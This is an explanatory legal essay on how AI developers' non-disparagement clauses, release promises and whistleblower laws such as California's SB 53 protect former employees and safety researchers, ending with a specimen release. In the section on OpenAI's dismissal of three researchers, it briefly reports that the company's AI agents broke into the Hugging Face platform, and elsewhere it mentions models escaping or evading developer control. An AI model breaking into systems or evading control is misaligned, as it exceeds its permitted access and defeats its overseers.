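An AI company's promise not to act against a researcher does not limit other companies' rights. A model may run on another firm's servers or connect to a customer's software, and the researcher needs permission from those owners as well. HackerOne's statement expressly leaves third parties free to act, and OpenAI requires some safety testing to comply with third parties' terms of service. A company that adopts HackerOne's wording agrees to make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if a third party sues. This could help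 show the researcher's motives, but it is not a substitute for the third party's consent.

HackerOne's statement does not mention account suspension, which is the gap researchers are most likely to notice. A researcher could argue that a company can't suspend someone for breaking terms from which it has exempted their work, but many terms of service let the company close an account for other reasons. Google advises people to use a separate account for testing because it "cannot guarantee" that they will get a disabled one back. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for safe harbors to cover suspensions as well as lawsuits, and notes that developers could commit to this by contract without waiting for legislation. Even with such a contract, a court would be more likely to award a wrongly suspended researcher money than to order the company to reopen the account, so the independent appeals process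 in the 2024 proposal might do more to keep the research going.

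## Regulators and statutes that act on the clause or the promise

If a non-disparagement clause is unlawful, a former employee has a defence even if the company withdraws its promise not to enforce the clause. Several American laws limit what such clauses can forbid, but most protect only reports to a government agency or to managers inside the company, so they do less for someone who wants to criticise an AI developer in public. Other laws let the government penalise a company that misleads people about its commitments.

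### The SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers

Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which took effect in August 2011, forbids "any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. The rule gives enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement as an example. The SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015) shows that a company can break the rule without doing either.

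The SEC imposed a $130,000 penalty on KBR, a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, over a confidentiality statement used in its internal misconduct investigations. Witnesses had to sign that they would not discuss their interviews without the legal department's permission and could lose their jobs if they did. The SEC knew of no case in which the statement had stopped an employee from contacting it, or in which KBR had tried to enforce it, but found a violation because the wording itself discouraged people from reporting. KBR's chief executive, Stuart Bradie, stressed afterwards that the company had never enforced the agreement.

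KBR also rewrote the statement and agreed to try to contact the American employees who had signed the old one since August 2011 and tell them that they needed no permission to approach the government. The SEC (2015) urged other employers to "review and amend existing and historical agreements". A company that leaves an overbroad clause in its signed contracts and only promises not to use it has not followed that advice.

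The hedge fund manager D. E. Shaw tried something close to a public promise. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023), new employees had to agree not to disclose confidential information to outsiders, with no exception for voluntary reports to the SEC. To receive deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars, about 400 departing employees also had to sign a release stating that they had filed no complaint with any government body.

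On 15 March 2017, after the SEC had brought ten cases under the rule in about seven months, D. E. Shaw emailed its whole staff. It told them that no agreement with the firm stopped them from giving regulators information about possible violations, and that they did not have to tell the firm if they did so. It put similar language in its internal policies, which employees had to acknowledge every year. But it did not change its employment agreement until April 2019, or its release until June 2023, when the SEC was already investigating. The SEC censured the firm and imposed a $10 million penalty.

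The email was clearer than most of what AI companies have written about their clauses. The SEC did not explain why the email was not enough, but the facts suggest some reasons. People hired after the email went out still signed a contract that forbade what the email allowed. Some departing employees received a letter repeating the old confidentiality term. The release created a worse problem, because an employee who had trusted the email and gone to a regulator would later have had to lie about having done so or give up the money. The SEC knew of one former employee whom the agreements had at first discouraged from contacting it.

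Starting in September 2023, D. E. Shaw also wrote to former employees who had joined after the 2017 email and never signed the corrected employment agreement, and to those who had signed a release on or after the date of that email. Someone who left in 2015 was in neither group and had left too early to receive the 2017 email. OpenAI's 2024 emails similarly left out people who had signed before 2019.

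Both companies settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's reading of its rule in either case. The rule protects a former employee who tells the SEC that a company misled its investors about safety, but not one who publishes the same accusation. It also applies to privately held companies. In 2023 one of them, the energy company Monolith Resources, paid $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

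### The complaint about OpenAI

In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to apply the rule to OpenAI. AP's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* (2024) describes a letter of 1 July to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. The letter referred to a formal complaint they had recently filed. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to waive whistleblower awards and to seek the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also objected that the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC.

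The exit agreement that Vox published lets employees give information to government agencies, which partly answers the complaint for people who signed that version. But Grassley, who had a copy of the complaint letter, wrote that it also raised concerns about OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. After the D. E. Shaw case, an exception in one document would not necessarily excuse its absence from another.

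OpenAI had by then released many former employees, but the whistleblowers' letter still asked the SEC to investigate the company's "prior NDAs" and review its current efforts, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). The May 2024 releases could not undo any earlier violation, although they might have reduced a penalty. As far as is known, the SEC has not announced any charges or settlement. It often closes investigations without telling the public, so its silence does not show that it found the agreements lawful.

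### Labour law and how to repudiate an unlawful term

Federal labour law can protect some public criticism. The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees, with or without a union, the right to act together over their pay and working conditions. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, applied it to severance agreements in *McLaren Macomb* (2023).

A Michigan hospital permanently furloughed 11 employees during the pandemic. It offered them severance pay if they agreed to keep the terms confidential and not to make statements that could disparage the hospital or harm its image. The Board held that the hospital broke the law by offering these terms, whether or not anyone signed or the hospital tried to enforce the agreement. It reasoned that the offer itself pressed employees to give up their rights in exchange for money. The Board also pointed out that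 those rights include taking complaints to third parties such as the press.

In September 2024, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld the finding against the hospital. The court did not decide whether the Board was right to abandon the more lenient standard it had adopted in 2020, because the hospital would have lost under that standard too.

The decision has since lost political support. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance that a predecessor, Jennifer Abruzzo, had issued on it. That changed the agency's priorities but not the precedent, which only the Board or the courts can overturn. For most of 2025 the Board had too few members to decide cases. It regained a quorum that December, with a Republican majority. As of late 2026, it is not known to have overruled *McLaren Macomb*. But new majorities often reverse decisions of this kind,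 so a former employee should check that it still stands before relying on it.

Even if fully enforced, the decision would leave out some of the people whose views on AI safety matter most. The Act excludes supervisors and independent contractors, and the Supreme Court has excluded managers who set company policy. The Act therefore probably covers a research engineer, but probably not the head of a safety team who hires and disciplines staff. The criticism must also relate to employees' interests as employees. An article about retaliation against safety staff easily meets that test, but one arguing that a new model could help terrorists may not. Anyone who wants the Board to act must normally file a charge within six months of the violation.

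The Board's decision in *Passavant Memorial Area Hospital* (1978) sets out what an employer must do to repudiate an unlawful act. The repudiation must be timely and unambiguous, and must identify what the employer did wrong. The employer must also publish it adequately to the affected employees, assure them that it will respect their rights in future, and commit no further violations. Abruzzo's guidance suggested that employers write to everyone who had signed an overbroad severance agreement to tell them that the terms were void.

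Few of the promises made in 2024 would meet the *Passavant* standard. OpenAI's statement to some former employees that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement is ambiguous and does not identify any unlawful term. The emails that released people from named provisions come much closer. Anthropic's comment on LessWrong admitted that its practice conflicted with its mission, but it lifted the clause only for safety concerns and reached only those who read the forum. Neither company was answering a labour charge or trying to meet the standard, so it would be unfair to fault them for missing it. Still, *Passavant* is a better model than a press statement for a company's letter to former employees.

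### California's law on frontier AI developers

The California Legislature wrote *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, for AI companies. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making, adopting, enforcing or entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting a violation of the statute, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single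 incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

Because SB 53 covers "enforcing" a clause, a developer that signed one with a safety researcher in 2023 could violate the statute by using it in 2027 to stop a protected report. The statute does not settle whether a former employee is still covered. It defines a covered employee by the person's responsibility for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and someone who has left no longer has that responsibility. A court could reasonably protect a person who had it when they learned of the danger, since a developer could otherwise silence its safety staff by waiting for them to resign. Contractors cannot make this argument because the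 legislature removed them from the whistleblower provisions before passing the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis.

SB 53 also protects reports to only a narrow set of recipients: the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists or outside safety organisations. If a former employee tells the Attorney General that a model can evade its developer's control and then publishes an essay about it, SB 53 protects only the report, so the employee still needs a release or an enforceable promise from the developer to cover the essay.

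The statute does make it easier for employees to learn their rights. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says employers must notify staff of their rights every year and ask them to acknowledge the notice. Large developers must also have an anonymous reporting process, with monthly updates for the person reporting and quarterly summaries for officers and directors.

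An older California statute may help more with public criticism. Section 12964.5 of the Government Code, as in force since 2022, voids a term in a separation agreement that stops an employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. These include harassment, discrimination and any other conduct that the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. The section does not limit whom the employee may tell. A former employee who publishes evidence that a company falsified safety reports required by law could argue that the non-disparagement clause is void to that extent. But the section does not protect criticism of risks that are reckless but lawful.

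### Penalties for false statements and broken frameworks

SB 53 also regulates what developers tell the public. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

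| Violation | Who can act | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A contract that blocks a covered employee's protected report, or retaliation for one | The employee | A lawsuit, in which the court can order the developer to stop and award a successful employee legal fees |
| A large developer's false or misleading statement | The Attorney General | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| A large developer's failure to follow its own framework | The Attorney General | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

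Legislators had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The embarrassment of a state lawsuit is likely to deter a company with billions in revenue more than the penalty would.

Because of these duties, Anthropic's policy commitment on non-disparagement may now be legally binding, though only the state could enforce it. If the commitment is part of Anthropic's framework under California's SB 53, the company must comply with it while it remains there. But the commitment appears in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic kept as a voluntary policy when it published a separate framework for SB 53 in December 2025. Anthropic can therefore argue that the duty to comply does not cover the policy. The Attorney General could reply that SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and that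 a company cannot escape that definition by publishing two documents. Anthropic's argument is probably stronger, because the duty applies to the framework that a developer publishes to meet the statute's requirements.

The ban on misleading statements applies regardless of which document a statement appears in. Suppose a developer tells the public that its staff can freely raise concerns about catastrophic risks, while its lawyers are threatening a former employee who did. The Attorney General could call the public statement misleading about how the developer manages those risks. The case would be much weaker if the developer had made the promise honestly in 2024 and changed its mind in 2026, because the statement would have been true when made. SB 53 also lets a developer revise its framework if it publishes any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

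A penalty would not release anyone from a contract. An employee could use the Attorney General's findings as evidence that the company made a promise and broke it, but would still need one of the contract defences to defeat a claim.

### New York and Congress

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) noted that the bill was awaiting the governor's signature when SB 53 passed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Its main duties start on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators dropped the bill's whistleblower protections before passing it, so the Act is more likely to matter to a former employee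 because it penalises false statements than because it offers a defence against a clause.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would do more to limit the clauses themselves. Senator Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would ban retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to the government or inside their company, and no contract could waive the rights it gives them. It would not create a general right to criticise an employer in public. Congress is not known to have passed it.

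### When breaking a promise is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat a broken promise as a violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the agency's 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The agency does not have to show that the company signed a contract or received consideration.

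The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their published privacy policies. The case most like withdrawing a promise is *Gateway Learning* (2004). The company had told customers that it would not share their personal information. It later rented out information it had already collected, and then revised its policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that the company had deceived its customers, and that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information people had provided under the old one. By analogy, a company would be vulnerable to the same charge if it invited criticism by promising not to enforce its clauses, then withdrew the promise and sued over criticism made before the withdrawal. The FTC's case would be much harder if the company gave notice and enforced the clauses only against later criticism.

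The FTC has protected workers before, although a former employee is not an obvious consumer. In 2017 Uber paid $20 million to settle FTC allegations that it had exaggerated what its drivers could earn. A promise that helps a company recruit safety researchers resembles Uber's claims about earnings. The FTC could also argue that customers and business partners trust a developer more when they believe its former staff are free to speak. That argument is weaker, since few people choose a chatbot on that basis.

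The agency would have the easiest case if a company never meant to keep its promise. A company that kept its promise for years before changing its mind could argue that it had misled nobody. The case would then depend heavily on whether the promise had sounded permanent.

None of this gives a former employee a defence to a claim under the contract. Courts have long held that private parties cannot sue under section 5, and a company's violation of it does not cancel the employee's obligations. The employee can complain to the FTC, but the agency decides whether to act and might take years. The Supreme Court's ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) also made it harder for the FTC to obtain money for the victims of a first offence. The most useful result would be an order or settlement requiring the company to honour its promise, because the company would then face penalties for breaking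 it.

The FTC opened an investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). Nothing public indicates that the investigation covers either company's non-disparagement promises.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

A promise about disparagement does not cover allegations of mishandling information, as a dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows. Around the start of October the company dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on its investigation of how its AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on its safety team. In its first statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI alleged that they had mishandled information "outside established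 company procedures". It did not accuse them of criticising the company.

The researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page letter and separate posts. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the evaluation organisation the company had asked to examine the incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls over 'abrupt' firing of OpenAI safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had implied he leaked its intellectual property, which he denied, and called the dismissals pretextual. In the letter, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

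Wang gave a different explanation, writing that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. All three worried that the dismissals would make their former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo it shared with NPR, the company agreed with the researchers' recommendations and denied dismissing people for raising concerns. OpenAI has not published the evidence for its allegations, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

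Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the research organisation LawAI, wrote, in a post Nolan quotes, that Californian whistleblower law protects disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company, but not "to private third parties or the press". Bullock knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. The post came before the researchers had given their side, and Bullock reserved judgment on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

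This fits the text of SB 53, which does not list outside evaluators among the people an employee can report to. But Korbak does not say he went outside the company without permission. If OpenAI assigned him to talk to METR, the dispute is about what that permission covered. Written limits on what he could share would have protected both sides.

SB 53 could still apply if any of the three researchers had warned a manager about a catastrophic danger. If an employee shows that such a warning contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The researchers' public statements do not establish that any of them gave such a warning, and there is no known lawsuit over the dismissals.

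OpenAI's 2024 promises would not help the three researchers challenge their dismissals. The promises limited how the company could use certain contract terms against people who had left, but they did not limit whom it could dismiss, and they left confidentiality obligations in force. The promises could matter to what the researchers wrote afterwards if any of the three is subject to a non-disparagement clause, which is not publicly known. OpenAI publicly disputed their letter and is not known to have invoked such a clause.

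## Releasing people one by one or amending everyone's contract: Pacific Bell and Microsoft

Statutes void only some non-disparagement clauses, so most former employees still depend on the company to release them. A company can release people one at a time, usually when they ask, or release a whole group on the same terms. Under California law, an employer can withdraw some promises to its whole workforce, even after they have become part of people's contracts, so a public promise to a group may be less dependable than it looks.

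### Pacific Bell's promise to its managers

In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell adopted a job-security policy for its managers. It would retrain and reassign managers who kept meeting its expectations, even if it eliminated their jobs. It said it would keep the policy "so long as there is no change that will materially affect" its business plan. In January 1990 the chief executive warned managers that the policy might not last. In October 1991 the company announced that it would end the policy on 1 April 1992 and replace it with one that allowed layoffs. Managers who stayed would get better pensions.

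Sixty former managers sued. The federal courts ruled against fifty-two of them because they had signed releases of their claims against the company. The other eight won in the trial court. The judge held that Pacific Bell could end the policy only if the change the policy described had happened, and Pacific Bell chose not to argue that it had. The Ninth Circuit then asked California's highest court whether the company could end the policy anyway.

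The California Supreme Court held in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), by four votes to three, that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration if it does so after a reasonable time, on reasonable notice, and without interfering with vested benefits, such as a pension that employees have already earned. Pacific Bell had kept its policy for about six years and given at least five months' notice. The Ninth Circuit followed this decision in its own *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* ruling and confirmed that the company had acted within its rights.

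Both sides agreed that the policy had become a unilateral contract, which the managers accepted by continuing to work. Justice Chin's majority opinion held that managers accepted the new terms by staying after the company gave notice, so the company did not have to pay them anything extra. The managers objected that a promise the company could drop whenever it liked was not a real promise. Chin replied that it was fully enforceable while it lasted. He also considered the policy's duration indefinite, because nobody could reasonably measure when a "change" had materially affected the business plan.

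Chief Justice George, dissenting, pointed out that Pacific Bell had told its managers this condition was "not intended to be an 'easy out'". The company had also conceded in court that the condition had not occurred, which it could hardly have known if the condition was impossible to measure. George also denied that people agree to give up a right by continuing to work. He warned that the majority's rule would let an employer promise job security when good staff were hard to find and withdraw it in a downturn, when employees needed it most.

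A year earlier the Arizona Supreme Court had taken the stricter view in *Demasse v. ITT Corporation*. ITT had promised hourly workers in its handbook that it would lay off the newest staff first. In the 1989 edition it added a right to change or cancel any policy, and employees signed to confirm that they had received the new handbook. In 1993 ITT began choosing whom to lay off by ability and documented performance, and within nine months it had laid off six long-serving workers before less senior colleagues.

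The court assumed that the seniority rule was part of the workers' contracts and held that ITT could not change it without an offer, the workers' agreement and new consideration. Continuing to work did not count as agreement or consideration, because otherwise a worker could keep the right only by quitting. Signing for a handbook did not show consent to lose the right either. But the court also held that a statement that only describes an employer's "present policies" is not a promise. In Arizona, then, "our policy is not to enforce these clauses" might give an employee nothing, while "we will not enforce them" might give current employees a right that the company cannot take back on its own.

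### A continuing policy or a benefit already granted

A promise not to enforce a clause has features of both the Pacific Bell and Microsoft examples. It resembles Pacific Bell's policy when a company makes it to its current staff and must keep choosing to honour it. Staff who keep working can argue that they have accepted the promise as part of their contracts, but under *Asmus* the company could later end it for those who still work there.

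The majority's reasoning applies much less well to people who have left the company. They cannot accept new terms by continuing to work, so the company would need some other form of agreement to change their contracts. But people who left before the company made its promise did not accept that promise by working either, so they need a release, a waiver or reliance on the promise.

*Asmus* is more useful to someone who joined or stayed because of the promise and left while it was in force. That person has already done all the work the company could have wanted in return, and can argue that the protection vested when they left, as severance pay might. The company would cite the court's remark that no court had treated job security as a vested benefit for private-sector employees. But freedom to criticise an employer, unlike job security, matters most after someone leaves. The employee's argument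 is good, although no court is known to have ruled on it.

Whether a company can later end its promise also depends on how the promise describes its duration. The California Supreme Court accepted that a contract lasting until an ascertainable event, such as the end of a war, has a definite duration. A promise not to enforce a clause "during your lifetime" probably meets that test. But a promise not to enforce it "while our mission requires openness" is as vague as Pacific Bell's, and the company could later argue that it may end the promise on notice.

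A release avoids the question of whether a public promise not to enforce a contract is binding. Pacific Bell could end its policy after six years, but the 52 managers who had released the company could not revive their claims. A company that releases a former employee gives up its claims against that person in the same way.

### What Microsoft promised in 2022

On 8 June 2022 Microsoft announced that it was giving up most of its American noncompete clauses, which stop people from joining or starting a competitor for a time after they leave. Pannoni and Coleman (2022), in *Microsoft announces four new employee workforce initiatives*, wrote that the company was "removing" the clauses from its US employee agreements and "will not enforce existing noncompetition clauses" there. Pannoni was a deputy general counsel and Coleman a vice-president for human resources. The change did not cover the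 most senior staff, whom Microsoft calls Partners and Executives.

News outlets disagreed about what Microsoft's announcement meant. GeekWire's *Microsoft to end non-competes for all but senior execs* reported that Microsoft would remove the clauses from existing agreements, which would be an amendment. ITPro's *Microsoft overhauls staff contracts, abandons 'non-compete clauses' to comply with state laws* reported that the company would ignore the existing clauses and drop them from future contracts. JURIST's *Microsoft announces changes to US-based workforce policies and practices* (2022) said that Microsoft "no longer plans to enforce" them, which sounds like a statement of intention.

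ITPro's reading is the most natural, because Microsoft would not have needed to promise not to enforce the clause if it had deleted it from every signed contract. "Removing" therefore probably refers to the standard agreement for new staff. No public copy of an amendment sent to existing employees is known. JURIST's version is too weak, because Microsoft wrote "will not enforce", said the change was "effective today", and added that the employees "will not be restricted by a noncompete clause". Existing staff therefore had at least a waiver, and those who stayed could argue that they had a contract like the one in *Asmus*.

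They would also have found reliance easier to prove than most critics would, because resigning to join a competitor is a large and well-documented step. In GeekWire's *Critics of non-compete agreements see progress in Microsoft policy change*, the human resources consultant Shannon Swift said that a noncompete could decide which of two otherwise equal offers a sought-after candidate accepted. A recruit who chose Microsoft because of its noncompete policy gave the company something it wanted.

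According to the same article, the announcement mainly helped experienced engineers and other well-paid staff, because a 2019 law in Washington, Microsoft's home state, had already banned noncompetes for employees earning less than $100,000. It covered thousands of people, but not general managers, vice-presidents or others at "partner" level and above. Microsoft did not explain what would happen to an engineer who signed an old agreement and later became a partner. It was also unclear whether the announcement released people who had already left and were still bound by a noncompete. "Existing" clauses would include theirs, but the rest of the passage is about employees.

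There are no known reports that Microsoft has since enforced a noncompete against someone the announcement covered, or withdrawn the promise. If Washington law governs the agreements, Microsoft probably could have withdrawn the promise with notice, because the California judges listed Washington among the states that follow the rule they adopted in *Asmus*.

A new Washington law makes Microsoft's promise much less important in that state. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on 23 March 2026, and from 30 June 2027 it voids almost all noncompetes for workers based in Washington, regardless of when they signed (Epstein Becker Green, *Washington state bans almost all noncompetes*, 2026). The ban has no exception for lawsuits against senior executives, so it should also free the leaders Microsoft left out. It does not affect legal proceedings that companies file before it takes effect. Noncompetes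 that accompany the sale of a business also remain enforceable (Cates, *Washington State Bans Non-Compete Agreements*, 2026). Microsoft's other American staff still depend on its promise or on their own state's law.

### Having to ask for a release

Requiring people to request a release can go wrong, as it did in 2020 when Michael Bloomberg, founder of the financial data company Bloomberg LP, was running for the Democratic presidential nomination. His rivals pressed him to free women who had signed confidentiality agreements with his company. On 21 February he announced that the company had identified three agreements from the past 30 years about remarks he had allegedly made, and that the women could contact it if they wanted a release.

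*Bloomberg says women involved in 3 non-disclosure agreements can ask to be released* (Siegel and Pecorin, 2020) quoted Donna Clancy, a lawyer for three former employees who had sued Bloomberg's company: "He's controlling the process. Who is going to call his company?" Clancy also noticed that the announcement did not rule out making the women return their settlement money. A campaign official later told ABC News that they would not have to, and that the company would attach no other conditions.

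A company that releases people on request can usually bargain over the terms. It might ask for money back, a new confidentiality agreement or an early look at what the person plans to publish. It can also take months to reply, which may be enough to kill a news story. A company that releases everyone at once gives up this leverage.

Bloomberg's offer also left people out. It covered complaints about his own comments but not harassment allegations involving his company, according to Mother Jones' *Bloomberg Agrees to Let Three Women Out of Their Nondisclosure Agreements*. Elizabeth Warren, a rival candidate, called for a "blanket release" and objected to his choosing who could speak. A group release can also leave people out if the company defines the group badly, as D. E. Shaw did when its corrective letters missed people who had left too early. But anyone can read the definition and see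 who is missing, while people outside the company can't tell which individual requests it has refused.

Case-by-case decisions also make unequal treatment more likely, even when nobody intends it. A well-known researcher with a lawyer may get a full release in a week, while a junior engineer accepts an email that only describes the company's plans. Different staff may use different wording, as OpenAI's emails to its former employees showed. If the company refuses to release people because they complained of discrimination, it could face a retaliation claim. The US Supreme Court held in *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997) that former employees can bring such claims under the main federal discrimination statute.

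However, an individual release can be better for the person who gets it than anything the company would give everyone, because it can identify each agreement by date and deal with unusual terms. The one Anthropic employee known to have a full release got more than the company's public promise offered. A group release has to describe hundreds of contracts in general language, and managers may keep that language narrow because so many people will benefit.

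Both individual and group releases can be hard to prove. A person with an individual release needs only to keep the email, but an editor or a new employer has to trust that it is genuine and complete, and may never see it if the release is itself confidential. A published group release is easy to check, but the person still has to show that they belong to the group. That could mean disclosing the agreement they signed, so the company should lift any secrecy about that agreement when it publishes the release.

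### When someone buys the company

A release also protects a former employee against a new owner. Because the release ended the employee's duty to stay silent, the seller has no right to enforce that duty and can't transfer one to the buyer, even if the buyer doesn't know about the release.

A waiver or a bare promise is less secure. In a merger, the surviving company generally takes over the old one's obligations along with its rights, so it cannot sue over criticism that the old company had excused. If a buyer instead acquires only the contracts, section 368 of California's Code of Civil Procedure preserves defences that existed before the former employee had notice of the transfer. These rules protect the employee for what has already happened, but they do not stop a new owner from withdrawing the waiver for the future, as the old managers could have done.

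The danger is mostly practical, because a buyer's lawyers will find the clause in the signed agreements but may never see an email from human resources or a comment on a forum. They might then send a threatening letter in good faith. A company can prevent this by filing a copy of the release with every agreement it affects and listing it in the documents it gives to a buyer. A former employee should keep a copy outside any account the company controls.

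### Why a company might decide case by case

Some agreements need individual attention, such as those with mutual clauses, which OpenAI excluded from its releases. In a negotiated settlement, the company may have paid a large sum specifically for silence, or a third person may have signed too. For example, a manager accused of harassment could have given up a claim in return for everyone's confidentiality.

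At a debate on 19 February 2020, Michael Bloomberg defended his company's agreements as ones "between two parties that wanted to keep it quiet". That is a good reason for the company to keep its own promise of secrecy, but a poor one for enforcing the woman's promise, because she can stay silent after the company releases her. Warren's draft, which Naughtie (2020) printed in *Elizabeth Warren challenges Michael Bloomberg to release ex-employees from NDAs*, let the other person choose whether to stay silent.

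A company can also release everyone except the people with difficult agreements. Having 15 mutual agreements doesn't justify making 500 people with ordinary ones write in to be released. The company can send the 15 a short document in which each side releases the other, and let them decide whether to sign.

### Binding the company to a whole group

Warren's draft release needed only Bloomberg's signature. It released obligations in any agreement between him or his company and "any other person", to the extent that they prevented disclosure of harassment, discrimination or other misconduct. A company can write a non-disparagement release in much the same way, without collecting hundreds of signatures.

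In California, the safest method is for an authorised officer to sign one release and for the company to send it to every member of the group. Sending it to each person removes any doubt that the company has "given" the release, and section 1541 of the Civil Code does not require anyone to pay or countersign. In New York, getting nothing in return does not invalidate a written release either, under section 15-303 of the General Obligations Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Release in writing without consideration or seal*.

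New York courts have been fairly generous about what counts as a release, though a company that wants certainty should still use the word "release". In an appellate ruling available on the database Casemine, a company's president had signed a document saying the company would hold one man solely responsible for a $5,500 debt. The court held that this necessarily released the other debtor, who had paid nothing for the release.

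Some legislatures have required employers to notify former workers, though employers sometimes object that they cannot find everyone who has left. Jenner & Block's *Employers Beware* explains that California gave employers until 14 February 2024 to tell people with void noncompetes that the clauses were void, including former staff employed after 1 January 2022. Washington's new law gives employers until 1 October 2027 to make "reasonable efforts" to notify current and former workers whose noncompetes are still in effect, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. An AI company that has its former employees' tax records and share accounts can probably reach nearly all of them.

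The company could also make a contract that names the group as beneficiaries. It could promise an independent organisation that it will never enforce the clauses, and the organisation could agree in return to keep a register and answer former employees' questions. Under section 1559 of California's Civil Code, people can enforce a contract made expressly for their benefit, but only until the parties rescind it. The contract should therefore forbid rescission without the beneficiaries' consent. English law has a simpler instrument, the deed poll, by which one party can bind itself to a named or described group without consideration. Either method could cover people the company cannot find, though a direct release is better for those it can find.

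An amendment that only removes an employee's duties does not need the employee's agreement if the company can remove them by release. The New York State Senate's *Written agreement for modification or discharge* requires the signature of the party against whom someone wants to enforce the change. If the change only frees the employee, that party is the company. To restore the duty, the company would need the employee's signature.

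The company needs the other side's agreement if the new text takes anything away from them or adds a burden, which even a generous-looking document can do. Suppose a company replaces a ban on all criticism with a ban that excludes safety concerns, but the new version requires employees to send their drafts to the company a week before publication. The company can lift part of the old ban on its own, but it cannot impose the notice requirement unless the employees agree. It also needs agreement to end its own obligations under a mutual clause, and usually if someone else who signed the contract would lose a right.

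### A specimen release

The following letter is for a fictional company with former employees under California law. It would need changes to cover mutual clauses or other countries.

> Acme AI, Inc., for itself, its affiliates and its successors, irrevocably releases everyone whose employment with it ended before 1 January 2027 from every obligation, in any agreement, not to disparage or criticise Acme AI or anyone connected with it, and from every obligation to keep the existence of those terms secret. This release takes effect when Acme AI sends it to you, and you do not need to reply. It covers past and future statements, whether or not Acme AI knows of them. Acme AI will not sue you, recover money or equity, or withhold any benefit because of a statement covered by this release. Acme AI's promises to you, and your duty to protect its confidential information, remain in force. Acme AI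 will publish a signed copy of this release, and everyone it releases may rely on it. Signed for Acme AI by [name and title], with the authority of its board.

| Phrase | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| "for itself, its affiliates and its successors" | The old agreement may protect several companies, and a buyer should see at once that the release affects it too. Acme needs authority from any affiliate that holds its own rights. |
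| "irrevocably releases" | "Releases" ends the duty now. "Irrevocably" makes it harder for Acme to argue later that it meant a temporary waiver. |
| "every person whose employment with it ended before 1 January 2027" | The date defines the group without relying on a list that may have names missing. |
| "in any agreement" | Some people signed similar terms when they joined, when they left and when they received shares. |
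| "or anyone connected with it" | Many clauses also forbid criticism of executives and investors. |
| "the existence of those terms" | People can explain that they used to have a duty of silence and no longer do. |
| "you do not need to reply" | Nobody loses the release by missing an email or by being afraid to answer it. |
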